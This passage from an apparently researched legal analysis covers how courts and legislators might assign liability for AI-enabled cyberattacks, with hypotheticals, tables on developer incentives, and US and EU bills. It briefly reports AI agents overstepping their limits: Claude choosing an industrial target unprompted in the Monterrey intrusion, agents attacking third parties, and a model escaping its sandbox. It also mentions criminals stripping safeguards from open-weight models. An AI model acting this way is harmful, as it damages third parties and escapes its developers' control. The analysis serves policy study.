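American courts already weaken this incentive in one respect by generally not letting victims use later safety improvements to prove earlier carelessness. Anthropic could therefore improve its detection after the campaign without effectively admitting fault. No similar rule protects earlier test results, and immunity for incident reports would not usually cover them because the tests come before any incident.

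Ramakrishnan suggests letting a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone if the model has clearly malfunctioned. A developer would then gain less from having no internal records of a risk, because the victim could get to a jury without them. This works less well for misuse, since a model that complies with a request because of a plausible lie has not obviously malfunctioned. More broadly, he proposes regulation that empowers government or neutral experts to check that developers are properly investigating and reducing risks. This deals with the problem more directly, because a company that has to test for a risk gains nothing from preferring not to know about it.

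### A criminal shuts down a hospital

Suppose a criminal with little technical skill uses a model to lock a hospital's computers and demands a ransom. The hospital cancels operations for nine days and loses $12 million. An ambulance has to take a stroke patient to another hospital 40 minutes away, and the delay leaves her partly paralysed. The table compares three versions of the attack. Its answers are judgements about how an American court might see the case, and the law varies by state.

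| | Closed model, careful monitoring | Closed model, ignored warnings | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | The developer bans the criminal within hours, but too late | Staff dismiss three alerts about the account over two weeks | The criminal downloads the model, removes its safeguards and runs it at home |
| Breach | Hard to prove | Strong case | Depends on the decision to release the model |
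| Factual cause | Arguable | Strong, if a ban would have stopped the attack | Hard, since similar models may be available |
| Crime as intervening cause | Probably a weak defence | Very weak defence | Weak defence if the developer knew the model could hack |
| Patient's claim | Probably fails | Best chance of success | Uncertain |
| Hospital's claim | Probably fails | Uncertain, because the loss is mostly financial | Weak |

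The patient has a stronger claim than the hospital because she suffered a physical injury. The hospital would have to argue that locking its computers damaged its property, or persuade the court to make an exception to the financial-loss rule. The patient may also have a claim against the hospital if its security was poor.

A developer that monitored carefully can show the court what it did. Negligence law does not require perfect safeguards, and courts can consider the model's benefits to others. Anthropic similarly argued, about GTG-1002, that the abilities the attackers exploited also make Claude crucial for defence. That is a fair reason to release a capable model, but it would not excuse the developer in the second version, because it could have banned one account without taking anything away from defenders.

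The third version is the hardest because anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall those copies or see how people use them. A court would have to concentrate on the release itself, asking whether the developer tested the model for hacking ability, whether it knew how easily people could remove the safeguards, and how much the release added to what attackers could already get.

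Ramakrishnan sees an advantage in negligence because it can cover such releases, whereas product liability may not apply if nobody sold the model. Kierans and his co-authors would encourage openness while holding developers responsible for releasing models with predictably risky capabilities. But the patient would first have to find out which model the criminal used and whether somebody else had modified it, and the developer would have no logs to help her.

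Open-weight models also help defenders; one helped Hugging Face investigate the July breach. A rule that made developers pay for every crime involving an open model would probably end most open releases, including useful ones.

Negligence law also gives a company an incentive to publish its model's weights rather than monitor the model, because monitoring produces evidence of every warning the company missed. Courts could reduce this incentive by treating the loss of monitoring as a foreseeable consequence of release that a careful developer would consider beforehand.

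### The attacker, the victim and the Monterrey water utility

The simplest argument against suing developers is that the attacker committed the crime and should pay for the damage. A second argument is that the victim could often have stopped the attack by changing a password, installing an update or keeping backups. If victims could recover their losses from an AI company, they might take less care.

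An attack in Mexico supports the second argument. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organisations. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, examines the intrusion at the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey. The attacker got into the office network in January. Claude then identified a server connected to the utility's industrial systems as a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in such systems. Claude tried a long list of passwords, but none worked.

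Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the systems that run the water supply. Claude relied on well-known techniques, and its main contribution was speed. Liu reports that Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice-president at Dragos, told the Senate's September hearing on rogue AI that the attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. That precaution costs almost nothing. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) described the case to the water industry on 7 May, so a utility that still uses a default password will have trouble claiming that it took reasonable care.

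But ordinary defences protected only part of the utility, since the attacker had already broken into its office network. Dragos concludes that organisations also need to watch for intruders inside their networks, because prevention alone will become less effective as models improve. The firm has a commercial interest in this advice, but the break-in supports it. Gaudette also said that many small and medium-sized American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks well.

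Victims often can't recover their losses from the attacker. Nobody has identified the person who attacked the Monterrey utility, and a spy in China is unlikely to pay an American court's judgment. A victim can sue the developer instead, but its own carelessness may reduce what it recovers. Most American states let a jury divide responsibility, so a hospital that ignored a critical update for a year might recover only half its loss. Some states also let the jury assign a share to the absent criminal. If that share is 80% and nobody else has to cover it, the victim may get very little even after proving that the developer was careless.

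The developer of a closed model may see one account attacking 30 organisations and can stop the attacks by banning it, whereas a hospital under attack sees only the attack on itself. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. The comparison suits stolen model weights better than misuse by paying customers, because nuclear operators do not sell access to their reactors. But the principle is sound for a developer that ignores clear warnings or skips an easy check.

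Courts can already apply that principle to the stroke patient under negligence law. Negligence law does much less for a company that loses only data and money, as most cyberattack victims do. Only a statute is likely to change that, unless courts adopt something like Ramakrishnan's wider duty.

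## Strict liability, liability shields and European product liability

Lawmakers and campaigners have proposed some statutes that would make developers pay for AI accidents and others that would shield them from liability. Most of these proposals deal with catastrophes or injured individuals, and few would clearly help an ordinary business that loses only data and money.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

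The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (July 2026) is a model bill for any state legislature to adopt. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an "abnormally dangerous activity". American courts already treat blasting with explosives this way. A company that blasts rock must pay for a neighbour's cracked wall even if it took every sensible precaution, and a frontier developer would likewise have to pay for any catastrophe its model caused.

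The bill counts a harm as catastrophic if it involves any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of something else whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the state

The first three can add up over twelve months. The last matters most for cyberattacks because it has no minimum for casualties or dollar losses. A model shutting down a state's power grid for a day would probably qualify, but the Hugging Face breach would not. The hospital that lost $12 million to a ransom attack would have to persuade a court that losing its computers was debilitating for the whole state.

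Under the bill, victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the injury. A developer could not use its terms of service to force them into private arbitration or limit what they recovered. It also could not make its business customers cover its liability under the bill. The state attorney general could also seek penalties.

The Future of Life Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), gives the institute's reasons. The most persuasive is that victims "can't prove what they can't see", because the developer holds the evidence about design, training and safety choices. The Hugging Face breach supports this, since much of what the public knows about OpenAI's missed warnings comes from reports that OpenAI chose to publish or allow.

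The comparison with explosives is weaker. Courts reserve this kind of strict liability for activities that remain very dangerous even when done carefully, but several of the 2026 break-ins involved missed alerts or badly configured tests, and better care might have prevented them. A legislature could still reasonably choose strict liability on the ground that carelessness is too hard to prove.

The thresholds also produce odd results. If an attack on a hospital network killed 99 people and did no other qualifying damage, their families would have to prove negligence, but one more death would give all the families a strict liability claim. They might not know for months which rule applied.

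The Future of Life Institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would designate frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) explains that courts are currently unsure whether models are products. Under the bill, victims would still have to show that the model was defective. No state is known to have enacted either bill.

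### The Illinois shield that OpenAI disowned

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026, used a similar threshold for the opposite purpose. Under the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer that met certain conditions would no longer be liable for "critical harms" caused by ordinary negligence, only for those it caused intentionally or recklessly.

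A critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. It also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting "with no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A cyberattack that a model launched unprompted could therefore qualify, but a ransom attack directed by a criminal probably would not. The shield would thus have protected developers in the cases where they have the most control over what the model does.

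The conditions were light. A developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a summary of its test results at release. It could redact trade secrets from both documents, and nobody outside the company had to approve the protocol or check the tests. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI had already signed, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

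Suppose a model attacks a payment network by itself and causes $900 million in damage. The victims could sue for negligence. If the damage reached $1.1 billion, they would have to prove recklessness, so the developer would be better protected after the worse accident. Limiting liability that could bankrupt a company may be justified, but a cap on the total would at least give the victims some compensation.

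Cutinello, reporting on an April hearing, described the bill as an OpenAI initiative. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes a Wired article in which Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI said that 90% of the people his group had polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As he described it, the poll question didn't mention the bill's conditions. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass.

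In May OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the safe harbour. According to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), she said that OpenAI had been silent on the safe harbour and that some people had taken this as an endorsement. That explanation is hard to accept if the bill was OpenAI's initiative, because the safe harbour was the bill's central provision. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315, the reporting and audit law that Illinois passed instead. An amendment to that law specified that it gives private citizens no right to sue, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

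SB 3444 missed a series of extended deadlines. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that on 22 May the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, which controls where bills go next. No later action is known. SB 3502, a bill with the opposite aim, would have created product liability claims against AI developers, but it had been waiting in committee since February, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3502* (2026).

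### Protection that a developer has to earn

Other proposals would protect developers from liability in exchange for disclosure or an outside check. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would give a developer immunity from civil suits over errors its AI product made while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish documents describing the model's tests, limits and intended behaviour, and keep them up to date. The immunity would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct.

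This division of responsibility is sensible when a doctor relies on a model's diagnosis, because she can read about the model's weaknesses and check its answer. It makes much less sense when an agent attacks a company's server, because the company never decided to rely on the agent, and publishing the agent's weaknesses doesn't protect the company. The RISE Act would rarely apply to cyberattacks anyway, since few of them happen while a professional is serving a client.

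Under a 2025 version of California's SB 813, private organisations licensed by the state would have certified AI models. If a certified model later injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this safe harbour before passing the bill in 2026.

A presumption based on certification is better than a shield based on paperwork, but its value depends heavily on who certifies. A developer choosing among competing certifiers would be tempted to pick the most lenient one. A certificate issued before release is also little evidence of whether staff later ignored an alert, so the protection should lapse if the developer fails to monitor the model properly.

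### Federal bills to make suing easier

The AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by a law firm, lists the grounds on which a developer could be liable:

- it designed the system badly
- it failed to warn of a danger
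- it broke an express promise about the system
- the system was unreasonably dangerous when the developer deployed it

A company harmed by an outside agent would still need to show that one of these applied. An agent that attacks third parties without being asked seems a good candidate for a design defect claim, particularly if the developer could have trained or contained it better at a reasonable cost.

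Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, circulated a broader draft in March 2026. According to a legal alert published by Mondaq, it would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims for harms including financial loss. That wording would help most cyberattack victims more than the Future of Life Institute's bill would, because Blackburn's draft doesn't require a catastrophe or a physical injury.

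In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed a draft of the CLAIM Act in the House. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm caused by the developers' AI agents. Third parties include companies like Hugging Face that are not the developer's customers. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reports that a leading Senate Democrat published a framework on catastrophic AI risks the same day. How much the CLAIM Act would help companies depends on whether they could recover purely financial losses.

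Liability has some support in both parties. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which leaves open who should pay. *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Democrats were preparing bills on company liability after winning both chambers of Congress in November.

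| Proposal | Effect on a developer's liability | Last known status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill | Pays for catastrophes regardless of care | Model text for states |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Pays for critical harms only if reckless or intentional | Returned to Assignments on 22 May |
| RISE Act | Immune over professional use if it discloses enough | Introduced June 2025; lapses on 3 January 2027 |
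| California SB 813, 2025 version | Presumed careful if certified | Safe harbour dropped before passage |
| AI LEAD Act | Faces federal product liability claims | Introduced September 2025; lapses on 3 January 2027 |
| CLAIM Act | Easier for third parties to sue | Draft published 7 October 2026 |

### Europe's path

In 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives, which are laws that EU member states must write into national law. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people and businesses bring negligence-type claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault caused what its system did. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned this directive in early 2025. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement.

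The other proposal became the revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. It replaces a 1985 law that did not make clear whether software was a product. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems used over the internet, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The old law still covers products that reached the market earlier, though a substantial update may bring an older system under the new directive.

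#### Who can claim, and for what

Only a natural person can claim, but she doesn't have to be the company's customer. A passer-by injured by a defective delivery robot has the same right to claim as the robot's owner. Compensation covers death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It covers financial losses, such as lost wages, only if they result from one of these harms.

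Businesses can recover very little under European product liability law. If a defect in a commercial AI agent caused it to wipe the servers of a photo-printing company in Lyon, the company could not claim for its lost sales or the cost of rebuilding its network, because it isn't a natural person, but a customer whose only copies of her family photos were on those servers could claim for their loss.

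A self-employed wedding photographer who also loses his files is a natural person, but the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. It also excludes property used *exclusively* for work. If the agent ruined a laptop that the photographer also used at home, he could claim for the laptop but not for the wedding pictures on it.

The directive mostly doesn't cover data theft either, since the owner still has an intact copy. A person whose medical records leak can seek compensation under EU data protection law, but a company whose trade secrets leak has to rely on national law. French courts are fairly open to claims for purely financial loss, while German courts are much more restrictive. The AI Liability Directive would have eased the burden of proof for companies making such claims, so its withdrawal matters more to businesses than to injured consumers.

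#### How the burden of proof works

The claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes one if the product did not comply with a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

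A further presumption, which seems designed for cases like AI, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the company can try to prove the opposite. A developer therefore gains less from having no internal records of a danger than it might under American negligence law.

The stroke patient in the hospital attack could use these rules in Europe, because she suffered a physical injury. A company's liability is not reduced when a third party also contributed to the harm. But her lawyers would have to show that a model which followed a criminal's instructions was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. No court has yet decided how the new rules apply to such a case.

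The directive also lets a company argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it controlled the product, although member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence would be hard to use after the incidents of 2026.

The Hugging Face breach would fall outside the directive even if it happened now. The victim was a company, and nearly all the agents ran an internal model that OpenAI had never placed on the market.

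### What a developer would spend on safety

An invented example makes these rules easier to compare. A developer is testing a model that might escape once and cause $1 billion in damage. The more the developer spends on isolation and monitoring, the less likely an escape is. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Safety level | Spending | Chance of escape | Expected damage | Developer's cost: negligence | Developer's cost: strict liability | Developer's cost: shield |
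|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 4% | 40 | 50 | 50 | **10** |
| Strong | 25 | 1% | 10 | **25** | **35** | 25 |
| Maximum | 60 | 0.5% | 5 | 60 | 65 | 60 |

Strong safety is best for society as a whole. It costs $25 million and leaves $10 million in expected damage, for a total of $35 million, compared with $50 million for basic safety and $65 million for maximum safety.

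Under negligence, a court asks whether another precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, as in the 1932 tugboat case. Reasonable care therefore requires moving from basic to strong safety, which costs $15 million and prevents $30 million in expected damage, but not from strong to maximum safety, which costs $35 million and prevents only $5 million. A developer with strong safety spends $25 million on precautions and owes the victims nothing if the model escapes anyway.

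Under strict liability the developer also chooses strong safety, because $35 million is the lowest figure in the strict liability column, but here it pays the victims after an escape. Under a shield like the one in Illinois, it chooses basic safety if spending nothing would count as reckless. It then pays only $10 million, and everyone else bears the expected $40 million of damage.

Whether a developer runs the test at all can depend on whether it faces negligence or strict liability. If the test is worth $30 million to the developer, running it yields a $5 million profit under negligence and a $5 million loss under strict liability. Strict liability therefore leads the developer to cancel a test whose total costs exceed its value.

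Courts also make mistakes, and evidence is often missing. Suppose victims of a careless developer can prove carelessness only a quarter of the time. Basic safety then costs the developer $20 million on average under negligence, less than the $25 million for strong safety, so the developer chooses basic safety. Strict liability avoids this problem because victims don't have to prove carelessness. But they still have to prove which model attacked them. If they could do that only a quarter of the time, the developer would choose basic safety under strict liability too. Better ways to trace agents would make both rules work better.

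### When the damage exceeds the developer's assets

Now suppose the developer has only $300 million. It can't pay more than that, so it treats a $1 billion accident as a $300 million one. Under strict liability, basic safety now costs it $22 million on average ($10 million in spending plus a 4% chance of losing $300 million), while strong safety costs $28 million. It chooses basic safety, and after an escape the victims are left with at least $700 million in uncompensated losses. The developer makes the same choice under negligence.

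The largest developers could survive a $1 billion judgment, but an attack on a national power grid might cost far more than any of them has. Higher damages would not make a developer more careful, because it already expects to lose everything in such a case. Liability therefore works worst for the largest disasters, which are the only ones the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill covers. This is a good reason to combine liability with rules that apply before an accident, such as required tests and outside audits.

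Compulsory insurance can also address the problem. If the developer had to buy $1 billion of cover, and the insurer charged a premium equal to the expected damage, basic safety would cost $50 million including the premium, and strong safety would cost $35 million. The developer would again choose strong safety, and victims could collect.

This works only if the insurer can tell strong safety from basic safety. If it charged everyone $40 million, the developer would save money by spending nothing on safety. An insurer would therefore have to inspect the sandbox, read the incident reports and perhaps refuse cover until the developer fixed a problem. It would need considerable technical expertise, and access that METR's investigators did not have.

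Nuclear power offers a partial model. Kierans et al. explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the American nuclear industry's liability at the insurance available to it, which lets victims get paid quickly but does not limit the harm itself. The operator of each large reactor must hold $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings total coverage to roughly $16 billion.

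Sharing the cost gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. The same arrangement could work for frontier developers, but there are only a handful of them, so each would have to contribute much more. A cap would also bring back some of the Illinois shield's weakness, because developers would pay nothing for damage above it. The cap would be easier to justify if developers had to carry a large amount of insurance and undergo independent inspections.

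### What insurers cover now

The insurance industry does not seem ready for this. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use, has offered optional clauses excluding claims over generative AI from general business liability policies. By late 2025 several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked state regulators for permission to use their own AI exclusions. These requests suggest that insurers are worried about claims they can't predict, though they may not put the exclusions in every policy.

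Insurers' main difficulty in covering AI is the lack of past accidents from which to calculate a premium. They can estimate how many houses will burn down in a year, and a fire in Ohio doesn't make one in Oregon more likely. But if thousands of companies run the same AI model, one flaw could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and newer specialist insurers cover losses from models' mistakes. These policies mostly suit companies that sell or use a particular AI tool, rather than a frontier developer that could be liable for a billion-dollar cyberattack.

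A victim may find insurance more easily than a developer can. Ordinary cyber policies often cover lost business and the cost of investigating a break-in and restoring data, and some insurers have added wording to confirm that they cover attacks involving AI. But since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. An insurer that pays a victim can usually take over the victim's right to sue the developer, but its claim is no better than the victim's, so the rule against recovering purely financial losses still applies.

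### Innovation, small developers and open models

A serious objection to strict liability is that developers do not collect all the benefits of what they build. Suppose the test that is worth $30 million to the developer would also help hospitals find flaws, and that this help would be worth $20 million to them but the developer could not charge for it. The test would then be worth $50 million to society and cost $35 million. Strict liability would still make the developer cancel it, because the developer would pay for all the damage and receive only part of the benefit. This objection is more convincing than a general complaint that lawsuits slow progress.

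Many people credit Section 230's protection of online platforms with making the modern internet possible. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) accepts its benefits but argues that it also let platforms become sources of disinformation and harm to children, and that lawmakers should not repeat the mistake. A government that wants more useful AI research could fund it directly. A liability shield instead leaves the victims of accidents to bear the losses, and helps careless developers as much as careful ones.

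Negligence law gives developers a reason not to test for dangers, and strict liability could also weaken that reason. If a developer has to pay for harm whether or not it was careless, test results matter less as evidence against it, and it has more reason to find and fix the problem. The results could still hurt the developer if a victim sought extra damages for recklessness.

At the Illinois hearing that Cutinello covered, a witness argued that imposing liability for the ideas AI produces would violate the First Amendment by restricting what the public can read and hear. That objection may be a real problem for a lawsuit over a chatbot's opinions, but it has little force against a claim over an agent that logs into someone else's server with stolen credentials.

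Small developers are right to worry about broad rules, since one lawsuit could ruin them even if they won. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill largely avoids this problem by covering only developers that use more than about 10^26 operations in a training run. It also exempts universities, business customers and ordinary users. But as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover smaller companies. Like SB 53, the bill does not cover small models trained for hacking.

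Compulsory insurance would be harder on a small developer, which would have to pay premiums before anything went wrong. Drivers face the same requirement, and those who can't afford insurance may not drive and leave the risk to pedestrians. The comparison is fair only if premiums reflect the risk. If insurers charge a lot only because they don't understand AI, the requirement could keep out a careful new company while established ones pay easily. A legislature could require a modest amount of cover at first and raise it as insurers gain experience.

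Open models are the hardest case. Under the institute's bill, a developer that releases a model's weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that any copy or modified version causes within five years. Suppose a small company downloads the model, removes its safeguards and sells the result, and a criminal uses it to shut down a port. The bill exempts the small company, though other laws do not, and requires the original developer to pay for damage it could no longer prevent.

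Defenders of the rule can reply that the developer chose to give up that control. The bill also limits the duty to foreseeable harm and to five years. Its general strict liability rule has neither limit, so the bill may be slightly more lenient toward open releases than closed ones. Even so, few companies would accept five years of potentially ruinous liability for a model they gave away.

The European directive is less strict, because it excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer can be liable for its defects, but the volunteer who wrote it is not. The exclusion protects hobbyists and university projects, but it may not cover a large company that releases a model's weights to attract customers.

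A better rule for open models might base liability, as negligence law might, on how much the release added to what attackers could already do. A developer that publishes a model no better at hacking than several free ones adds little, but one that publishes the first open model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems takes a much larger risk and should have to show that it first tested the model and considered a limited release. Courts would need good evidence of what other models could do at the time, so the rule would depend on developers reporting their test results honestly.
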